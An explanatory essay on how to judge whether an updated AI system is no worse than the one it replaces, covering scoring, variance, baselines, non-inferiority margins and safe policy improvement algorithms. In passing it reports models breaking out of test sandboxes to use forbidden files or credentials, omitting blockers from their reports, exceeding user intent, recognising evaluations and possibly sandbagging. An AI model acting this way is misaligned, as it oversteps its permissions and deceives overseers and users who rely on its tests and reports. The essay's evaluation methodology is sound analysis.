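# What it means for an updated AI system to be no worse than the one it replaces

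## What changes when an AI system is updated, and what has to be compared

Companies often change the AI systems they run. A chatbot or coding assistant may keep the same name for years while getting a new model, new standing instructions or new server software many times. Each time, somebody has to decide whether the changed system is fit to replace the one in use. A natural minimum is that it should be no worse. But an update usually makes some answers better and others worse, so one person may take "no worse" to mean that the average answer will not get worse, and another that no user will lose anything. These two readings can lead to opposite decisions about the same update.

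An update changes the system's policy, which is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to turn a situation into an action or an answer. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards. A language model's policy is nearly always random, meaning the same question can get different answers, so it is written as a set of probabilities, where π(a | o) is the probability that the system takes action a when it observes o. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, list four components that together determine these probabilities. The first is the model with its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second is the generation settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The third is a prompt template, which supplies the fixed text around the observation,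 and the fourth is a parser, which extracts an action from the model's output. Changing any one of the four can change π.

Theorists differ on what counts as part of an agent's policy. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits the policy into a base model and a scaffold (prompting, memory and the routing of tool calls) but counts the tools as part of the environment. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the tools in the agent, along with its prompts and code. The second convention is more useful for judging updates, because a user whose search tool stops working gets worse answers however the tool is classified. An update is therefore any change that alters the policy, and the baseline is the policy to which the new one is compared, usually the one now in use.

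### Updates that leave the weights alone

Many updates alter the model's weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning (further training on selected data), further reinforcement learning, distillation into another model, and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). Other updates leave the weights unchanged. The same paper lists changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds changes to the software and hardware a provider uses to run the model. Two episodes at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how much such changes can matter.

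In August 2025 users began to complain of poor answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) traced the complaints to three infrastructure bugs. The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and after a routine change in load balancing on 29 August the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. The second, a misconfiguration, occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong in the answer, so the reply to a question in English might contain a stray Thai or Chinese word. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates program code into instructions for the chips, and it corrupted a shortcut for finding the most probable next words. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, pointed out that Anthropic had always said it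 does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. However, a botched upgrade of the serving software degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

The episode of spring 2026 lay one layer further out, in the product. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, the serving layer was sound this time, and three product changes had made Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, worse:

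- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for an answer that the screen seemed frozen. Its own tests had found slightly weaker results and much shorter delays. Users preferred the stronger results, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
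- On 16 April it added a length limit to the system prompt: at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final response unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had turned up no regression. A broader set of evaluations then included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Outsiders have trouble seeing changes of this kind. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. Vasilyev found three changes to the services that shifted the answers but left little or no trace in the interface, so the baseline can change while someone is measuring it.

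### Scores, and the standard behind them

A comparison of two policies needs a score: a number for how good an outcome is for a user or on a task, with higher meaning better. Cai and colleagues write r(t, o) for the score of output o on task t. Since the output is random, a policy's result on one task is an expected value, the average score weighted by how often each outcome occurs:

V(π, t) = E[r(t, o)], with o drawn from the policy's answers to t.

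Averaging again, over the tasks that users actually bring, gives a single number for the whole policy:

J(π) = E[V(π, t)], with t drawn from the users' tasks.

J summarizes the distribution of scores, which is the share of users or tasks at each score. Very different distributions can have the same J.

The score is useful only if judges hold both policies to the same standard, and standards drift. While the complaints about Claude Code were still unexplained, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentioned a rival theory, that users had simply grown accustomed to something that once felt magical. Anthropic's investigation showed that the product had changed, but the effect the rival theory describes is also real. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare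 answers from two anonymous models, and kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the period with most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. So last spring's rating of the old policy is a poor comparison for today's rating of the new one, and the same judges should score both in the same period.

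When a model replaces the human judge, scores can still shift because the judge itself is updated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined AI grading of essays and found that moving from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next shifted scores by 133 points, about two thirds of a rubric step on each of five competencies. A similar update in another model family shifted them by 125 points in the opposite direction.

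### Three sources of variation

Even with a fixed standard, scores vary for reasons that one has to keep apart.

A change to an AI system can affect some users and tasks more than others. In the 2025 incident, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, and some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. A change can also affect people differently because they want different things from a system. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 public posts by people who objected to changes in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and to its retirement. Many of them did not consider a newer model an adequate replacement, because they valued a way of working or conversing that had formed over long use. The posts were collected from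 a protest hashtag, so they show that a newer version can leave some people worse off, but not how common such losses were.

Results also differ between repeated runs of the same task. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, but systems without such a bug vary too. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt, but only 15.5% of them in every one of five attempts. *Towards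 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term outcome consistency for getting the same result on repeated runs.

The law of total variance ties the two together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to language models:

total variance = variance of the expected scores between tasks + average variance between repeated runs of one task.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a between-task part of 0.143 and a between-run part of 0.040 for an agent running on Claude Sonnet. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

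Unlike the variation among users or between an agent's runs, our own uncertainty shrinks with more data, because it comes from having tested a limited number of tasks a limited number of times. Wang gives the example of a quiz of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, A's score would typically change by about five on another equally good set of 100 questions, so B's lead means very little. Having too few repeats is just as much of a problem. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time, and settling the differences they saw would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each combination.

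Testing the old and new policies on the same questions avoids some of this uncertainty, because the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out of the difference between them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models with around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if they are scored separately. Pairing the answers by question and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

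Whether an update is "no worse" can depend on differences between users, variation between repeated runs, and the limits of the data. Some users may gain while others lose. Results may also become less steady. A user who used to get a 6 every time may now get a 10 on six runs out of ten and a 0 on the other four. The expected score is still 6, but the system now fails on four runs in ten. Limited data restricts which losses the tests can rule out. Several weeks of tests without a regression did not rule out the 3% drop from Anthropic's length limit. The margin is the largest loss that still counts as "no worse", and it determines how large a loss the tests must be able to exclude.

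### Ten users, five updates

The differences between the criteria are easy to check by hand in a small example. Suppose an assistant has ten users, six in group A and four in group B, each representing a tenth of all users. Each number below is one user's expected score, averaged over repeated runs. These scores are assumed to be known exactly, so the only remaining variation is between users.

| Policy | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
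|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Update 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Update 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Update 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Update 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Any one of the five updates could replace the old policy, whose average is 5.6. Each column shows the same user throughout. A1, for example, has a 2 now and would have a 1 under Update 1 or a 4 under Update 2.

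Sorting a row from low to high gives the distribution of scores but removes the names. For the old policy, the sorted list is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9. An update that only swapped the scores of A1 and A6 would leave this list and its average unchanged, but would lower A6's score by seven points. The criteria differ on whether that swap counts as harm.

These criteria fall into five families. An average criterion requires that the mean score over all users does not fall. Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions, and its first-order form requires that, for every threshold, the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to score above it. A tail criterion requires that the average over a given share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, does not fall. Group non-degradation requires that each named group's average, here A's and B's, is at least what it was under the old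 policy. Per-user non-degradation requires that no single user or task gets a lower expected score than before.

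## Setting the baseline, the outcome measure and the permitted loss

Each of the five criteria compares a new policy with an old one on some score, and each can be adjusted to allow a small loss. Before applying any of them, someone has to choose the old policy, the score and the largest loss to allow. These choices can determine whether the new policy passes, whichever criterion is used.

### Which policy to compare with

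Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported how often Claude models used files or credentials that were out of bounds in tests. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, a recent model from another Claude line, and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier version of Mythos. The new model is a large improvement on Mythos 5, with about a twelfth of its violation rate, but is roughly level with Opus 5.5. If the true difference between those two is 0.2 points, detecting it reliably would take around 120,000 scenarios per model. A customer who had been running Mythos 5.1, the version in between, would also need that version's rate to know whether their own system had become safer.

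The same thing happens when a developer summarizes results in words. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved about as well in tests as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all other earlier Claude models. So whether Mythos 5 was a step back depends on which predecessor is the baseline.

The natural baseline for a decision about switching is the policy now in use, because that is what users will lose. Cai and colleagues use it in their theory of agents that modify themselves, where each adopted candidate becomes the reference for the next and the reference data must then be refreshed. However, the current policy may be performing badly. At the height of Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, almost any update would have looked good by comparison. Small permitted losses can also add up when the baseline moves with every update.

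The first approved policy is a fixed baseline, which suits a regulator who examined that system and wants to know whether its successors still deserve the approval. But it becomes easier to beat over time. Suppose the developer in the ten-user example installs Update 1, which raises the average from 5.6 to 6.4, and later considers replacing it with Update 2, whose average is 5.8. Update 2 beats the original policy by 0.2 but would lower users' current average by 0.6.

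Using the best policy so far as the baseline would protect that gain, but the best measured score is probably due partly to luck. If ten policies are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of one point, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 points too high. An equally good new policy would then look worse than the baseline, so testers should score the baseline policy again alongside the new one.

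The last candidate is no AI, which is the right comparison when deciding whether to run a system at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes such an exercise from Anthropic's assessment of biological threats. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The extra days saved are a benefit to a legitimate researcher but a reason for anyone worried about weapons to call the newer model worse, so even a well-chosen baseline doesn't settle whether saving more time counts as an improvement.

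Developers also judge models against an absolute standard, and a model can be safe enough to release but still be worse than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, the risk that it acts on aims its developer did not intend, as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. For Opus 5, Anthropic reached an absolute verdict partly by comparison. It had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low risk, and it concluded that Opus 5 did too because Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. This reasoning depends on the earlier assessment of Fable 5 being correct.

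Whatever the baseline, the comparison has to be between whole policies, including their safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards. Pogorelec explains that when Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers instead. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Some users will therefore notice a change caused by the safeguards, which a test of the bare model would miss.

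### When the score and the true value differ

A score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the answer helped. Cai and colleagues give a bound on how much this can matter. Suppose the score of an outcome never differs from its true value by more than e. The new policy's true average is then at least its measured average minus e, and the old policy's true average is at most its measured average plus e. Subtracting the second from the first, with g for the measured gain, gives

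true gain ≥ (new measured average − e) − (old measured average + e) = g − 2e.

In the ten-user example, Update 1 has a measured gain of 0.8, so it is a true improvement as long as e is below 0.4. Update 5 has a measured gain of only 0.1, so the scores would have to be accurate to within 0.05 on a ten-point scale to establish that it is an improvement. Few measures of an AI system's usefulness are anywhere near that accurate.

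The full 2e is lost only if the score overrates everything the new policy does and underrates everything the old one did. An error common to both cancels out, so a lenient judge who adds a point to every answer doesn't change the comparison. But if developers train or select the new policy using the score, we should expect errors in its favour, because they will favour outcomes that the score overrates as well as outcomes that are really good.

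This is also why the bound needs e to hold for every outcome. Suppose a judge scores nearly all answers correctly but gives a 10 to one kind of confident nonsense that deserves a 0. If the old policy produces such answers 1% of the time and the update produces them 20% of the time, they inflate the old policy's average by 0.1 points and the update's by 2. Checking the judge only on the old policy's answers would find almost no errors.

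### Models that suspect a test

A score can be perfectly accurate about what happened in a test and still mislead, if the model behaves differently when it suspects one. Say that tests flatter the old policy by an amount b(old) and the new one by b(new), compared with their behaviour in real use. Then

gain in use = g − (b(new) − b(old)).

Equal flattery cancels, and the comparison goes wrong when an update changes how much the model's behaviour depends on being tested.

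AI models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic had already found significant rates of such awareness in Mythos 5, and noted that the model did not always put it into words. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights of OpenAI's report discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

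Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores for a new model mean developers are losing ground. The awareness figures alone don't establish this. They measure how often a model considered that it might be in a test, and a model may consider this without acting differently. But the worry is reasonable, because a tester who sees equal scores and rising awareness can no longer assume that b(new) and b(old) cancel.

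The bias can also lower scores. In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, and a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on one set of biology tests. Mowshowitz mentions sandbagging as a concern there, but says this comes more from a general worry than from those scores.

### Using an old trial to judge a new model

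The most direct way to address both problems is to measure what happens to people. In medicine, that means a randomized trial in which some clinicians work with the model and others work without it, but trials are slow and developers update models often. In *Just Trial Once*, a paper at the 2025 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Chen and Oberst examine what can be learned about a later model from a finished trial of an earlier one.

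Where the two models give the same output for a patient, the trial already shows what followed from that output. Where they differ, the trial may provide no evidence, and a cautious analyst has to allow for the worst possible outcome, so even a small amount of disagreement can substantially lower the guaranteed rate of good outcomes. Suppose the new model agrees with the old one on 90% of patients, and 80% of those patients did well in the trial. The trial then guarantees a good outcome for only 72% of all patients under the new model (0.9 × 80%), because the other 10% might all do badly.

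Applying the old trial's results requires an assumption even for patients who get the same output from both models, because clinicians may react differently to a model they trust more. Chen and Oberst assume monotonicity, meaning that a better-performing model leads to outcomes at least as good for the same patient and the same output. The old trial then gives a lower limit on outcomes with a more accurate successor. The assumption is plausible when extra trust makes clinicians act on correct warnings that they used to ignore. It can fail when they stop checking the output, because the errors that remain in a better model may then do more harm than the same errors did before.

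### Several measures at once

Most developers publish dozens of measures, and an update rarely moves them all in the same direction. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, had mixed results, for example. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". This regression is awkward because a user who reads only the final report may well rate it higher if it leaves out the bad news.

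One could add the measures up with weights. With equal weights, a gain of 5 on workplace conduct and a loss of 4 on honest reporting come out as a gain of 1, and the update passes. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, show why this is not enough when each measure matters in its own right. Their method extends SPIBB, which learns a new policy from records of the old one and stays close to the old one where the records are thin. They write J for a policy's expected score on measure k and require

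P(for every k, J(new, k) − J(baseline, k) > −ζ, given the data) > 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the permitted loss and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the measures falls by ζ or more. The developer still uses the weights to choose among the policies that pass. Setting them badly may lead to a less useful policy, but the requirement protects every measure either way.

To find such a policy, the algorithm goes through the situations one by one. In each, it allows only changes that it estimates will not lower any of the measures, and it limits how far the new policy may move from the old, with a tighter limit where the data are uncertain. Keeping the old policy always satisfies these conditions, so there is always at least one solution. Adding measures increases the error term only slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of their number. Satija and colleagues also applied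 the method to hospital records, to learn when to give sepsis patients fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

The guarantee can be loose, though. The loss on each measure is at most ε·v/(1 − γ), where ε limits how far the policy may move, v is the largest value attainable and γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the permitted loss is as large as v. A useful guarantee over long tasks needs a much smaller ε, which leaves the algorithm little room to improve anything. The proof also assumes a finite list of situations and actions, which a language model's conversations don't have, so the requirement carries over to such models more than the algorithm does.

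If it permitted no loss, that requirement would have ruled out GPT-6.2 and probably many other releases. OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model improved on Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but regressed in those about surveillance and influence operations.

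A regression on one measure can also be a reason to repair the policy before judging it. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, so Codex users get a different policy from people who use the model without those instructions. OpenAI also changed when the models refuse high-risk requests, after finding them less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). Mowshowitz reads that fix as only partial.

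### Rates and totals

Developers usually report failures as a rate, but the total number of failures can rise even as the rate falls. If an update cuts failures from 2 to 1 per million uses while use triples, total failures rise by 50%. When use grows by a factor of k, the rate has to fall to 1/k of its old value to keep the total the same.

Growth of this kind is an ordinary result of improvement, because people tend to use more of something when it gets better and cheaper. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are cheaper than their predecessors and up to 30% faster.

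The rate of failures per use matters most to someone about to send a request. The total number of failures matters more to a bystander who may suffer from other people's use, or to an insurer who pays for all of the failures. But the total also needs a baseline, because the extra uses may replace work that people did more dangerously by hand. In that case, the AI system's failures go up while overall harm goes down. A rate also needs a stable unit. One "use" might have been a single question last year and may now be a day of unsupervised programming, so failures per use could rise even though the system makes fewer mistakes per hour of work.

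### How much loss to permit

Medical researchers have long had to show that one thing is no worse than another. A new drug may be cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, and then it is enough that it works about as well. They show this with a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial they fix a margin m, the largest loss they are willing to accept, and the null hypothesis, the claim that the data must overturn, is that the new treatment is worse by at least that much:

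null hypothesis: new − old ≤ −m.

Researchers reject the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least the permitted loss, m, if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above −m. The burden of proof is on the new treatment, and weak data count against it.

An ordinary significance test reverses the burden of proof, because it presumes no difference until the data show one. Suppose the old policy solves 80 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 72 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the update made no difference. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 4, so the data don't rule out a severe loss. Now suppose each policy gets 10,000 tasks, and the old one solves 80% and the new one 78.8%. This loss is significant, with an interval from 2.3 points down to 0.1.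 With a margin of 3 points, the update is still non-inferior, because the data rule out a loss that large.

The phrase "margin of error" can lead to the same mistake. Anthropic described Opus 5.5's results on election integrity as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". That margin measures how imprecise the test was and widens as the test gets smaller, so a developer who accepted every loss within it would allow larger losses on smaller tests.

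Researchers fix m in advance because anyone who has seen the result can choose a margin that the update passes. Drug regulators base the margin on how much better the old drug is than a placebo. If the margin were as large as that whole advantage, they could approve a drug that does nothing, so a common rule is to preserve at least half of it. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the ten users would average 5.0 with no assistant. The old policy's advantage is then 0.6, and preserving half of it means a margin of 0.3. Update 4 fails because it lowers the average by 0.4, from 5.6 to 5.2. With a margin of 0.5 it would have passed, even though it removes two thirds of the assistant's benefit.

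The margin also needs a unit. Pogorelec reports that, in a test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. That gain can be expressed as 8.3 percentage points, a 10.2% relative increase, or a 44% reduction in the share missed. The unit also affects how large a loss seems. A rise in serious failures from 0.1% to 0.2% looks negligible in points but doubles the risk for the people affected, so a margin for rare and severe failures should be a ratio.

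Stricter margins require more test tasks. If both policies truly solve 80% of tasks, a test needs about 2,800 tasks per policy to have the usual 80% chance of showing that the new one is not worse by 3 points. A margin of 1 point requires about 25,000. Giving both policies the same tasks reduces these numbers. If an update has to pass on ten independent measures, with an 80% chance of passing each, an update exactly as good as the old policy will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

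Sloppy trials are another danger because they make treatments look alike. If half the patients forget their pills, a good drug and a poor one give similar results. Two policies also look alike when the tasks are so easy that both solve nearly all of them. Testers can guard against this by including a deliberately weakened policy and checking that the test detects the difference.

More data will not remove the error in the score itself. If L is the lower end of the confidence interval for the measured gain, e is the most the score may be off by, and m is the margin, a careful judge should require L − 2e > −m. For an update that is exactly as good as the old policy, L approaches zero as the data grow, so the condition can hold only if 2e is smaller than m. If a developer promises a margin of 1 point but the score may be off by 2, no amount of testing with that score can confirm that such an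 update meets the margin.

French railway practice requires a new transport system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "globally at least as good" as an equivalent existing one, a principle described in the European railway standard EN 50126. "Globally" refers to the total risk, so a supplier may accept more risk from one hazard in return for less from another, a trade that Satija and colleagues forbid. "At least" sets the permitted loss at zero. In a statistical test with m = 0, a new system exactly as safe as the old one would pass only 2.5% of the time. But engineers can also use qualitative arguments under GAMAB, comparing two signalling systems part by part and explaining why the new one should fail no more often. Nobody can yet compare two sets of model weights in that way, so a developer who wants to claim "at least as good" has to rely much more on tests, and to say how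 large a loss those tests could have missed.

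## No worse on average

The French railway principle compares the total risk of two systems. The expected-value criterion does the same with scores: a new policy is no worse than the old one if its average score J is at least as high,

J(new) ≥ J(old),

or J(new) ≥ J(old) − m if the developer permits a loss of m.

In the ten-user example, the old policy averages 5.6. The five updates average 6.4, 5.8, 6.0, 5.2 and 5.7, so with no margin only Update 4 fails. It raises the two lowest scores, 2 and 3, to 4, but seven other users lose a point each. Update 1 has the highest average, but it lowers A1's score, already the lowest, by a point. Update 3 passes even though it lowers the scores of three of the four users in group B.

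### What speaks for the average

The criterion is complete, meaning it can rank any two policies, because either one has a higher average or they tie. Stricter criteria can leave two policies unranked because each is worse than the other for somebody. A developer who has to run one of the two then can't use the criterion to choose.

This standard is also easy to test. A tester needs a random sample of tasks and a score for each answer, but doesn't need to know who the users are or how each fared under the old version. The sample size depends on how much the scores vary and how small a loss the test must detect. It hardly depends on the number of users, so a sample large enough for a product with a hundred thousand users is large enough for one with a billion.

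A developer who knows the average gain in each of two countries can also calculate the overall average by weighting each country's gain by its number of users. Update 1's average gain of 0.8 points per user adds up to 8 points for the ten users, or 800,000 for a million users like them. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the ten, and who cared only about their expected score, would choose between updates by average gain.

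But adding up the points makes sense only if a point is worth the same to everyone. Update 3 raises group A's score by eight points and lowers group B's by four. If group A wants help with party invitations and group B is asking about medication, B's loss may well matter more than A's gain. The developer can give B's tasks more weight in the score, but people who disagreed about the update will then disagree about the weights.

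### From proof to confidence

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program in *Gödel Machines* makes a change only after proving that the change is useful, as measured by a utility function that its designers chose. Schmidhuber's later survey *2006* (2007) gives cumulative future expected reward as an example. With that function, the Gödel machine applies the expected-value criterion and accepts only proof as evidence. It may even delete its proof searcher if it can prove that this raises expected reward.

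A proof has to start from axioms. The Gödel machine's axioms describe its hardware, its original code and whatever its designers know about the environment, and nobody can write such a description of the people who will use a chatbot next month. Researchers in safe policy improvement, a branch of reinforcement learning, settle for statistical confidence instead. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from a requirement known as the percentile criterion:

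P(J(new) ≥ J(old) − ζ, given the data) ≥ 1 − δ.

This condition applies to just one measure, whereas Satija and colleagues impose it on every measure. As before, ζ is the permitted loss and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Among the policies that meet the condition, the developer wants the one with the highest expected score.

The confidence level 1 − δ applies to the estimate of the average, not to what happens to any one user. Suppose the old policy always scores 8.5, while the new one scores 10 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth. The new average is 9, and with enough data a developer can be 99.99% confident that it beats the old one. More data will reduce δ, but one answer in ten will still be worthless. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits high-probability bounds with protecting against worst-case outcomes. They do protect against an unlucky set of data that makes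 a poor policy look good, but they don't protect a user from an unlucky answer.

### Testing one candidate, or returning none

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this kind of requirement into a procedure, HCPI for short. The user chooses δ and a lowest acceptable average, for which the old policy's own average is the obvious choice. The algorithm then works from records of earlier policies in use:

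1. It puts a fifth of the records into a training set and searches them for a single candidate, the policy that it predicts will do best among those likely to pass the final test.
2. It estimates the candidate's average from the other four fifths. Because another policy produced these records, it has to reweight them. If the candidate would take a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the old policy took it with probability 0.2, the record counts three times. For a sequence of actions, the algorithm multiplies the ratios.
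3. It calculates a lower confidence bound, a number that will exceed the candidate's true average with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound reaches the lowest acceptable average, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy can stay in place.

Testing only one candidate matters because a test that wrongly passes a bad policy 5% of the time may pass at least one of two bad policies up to 10% of the time, and a search may try thousands of policies. The option to return nothing also matters, because with very few records no algorithm could guarantee an improvement.

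Thomas and colleagues tried the procedure on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The most cautious version never changed the policy with 50 recorded trips, but it found safe improvements with 900. Versions that used statistical approximations needed fewer trips. In repeated runs with an allowed error rate of 5%, the procedure wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car, and never in a small grid world or in an advertising task that used a large company's data.

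These low error rates are reassuring, but the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the experiments, the lowest acceptable average was an estimate of the old policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a new policy can pass and still be worse than the old one. The guarantee also limits only how often the procedure returns a bad policy, and a larger share of the policies it returns may be bad. If 990 of 1,000 candidates are worse than the old policy and δ is 0.05, about 50 of the 990 may pass. Even if all ten good candidates also pass, five out of six approved policies will be worse than the one they replace. A developer whose ideas rarely work therefore needs a much smaller δ.

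Repeating the procedure increases the risk. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds when δ is 0.05.

### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

HCPI searches freely and then tests the result, while SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues' method, restricts the search. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability of taking that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. Suppose the old policy recommends rest, physiotherapy and surgery for some injury with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the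 records contain very few surgeries. The new policy keeps surgery at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to rest or physiotherapy, whichever has the higher estimated value.

The experiments of 2019 were tiny by today's standards. In one, an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares by moving up, down, left or right, but it didn't always move in the direction it chose. Laroche and colleagues generated a random set of records, trained a policy on it with each algorithm, and computed each policy's true expected score. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%. They ran the same test on randomly generated environments, where SPIBB beat the existing algorithms on both measures. The worst 1% are the runs with the unluckiest records. Because each run's result is an expected score, even this figure describes averages and not users' worst experiences.

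One variant could lower the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it. It was even safer in these experiments and usually scored higher, but it had no proof of safety. A successor, Soft-SPIBB, replaced the threshold with a sliding limit, so that the new policy could move further from the old one where the data were better. It was published with a claimed proof of safety, and two later works repeated the claim.

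Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof fails because it assumes that uncertainty grows very little from one step to the next. The average uncertainty about the next step must be less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one, where γ is the weight on later rewards. Suppose a single action leads to one of four endings with equal probability. If the records contain 100 visits to the starting point, each ending has about 25. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of visits, so it is about twice as large for each ending as for the start. With γ at 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05, so even two endings would violate it. In the random environments used to test Soft-SPIBB, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere.

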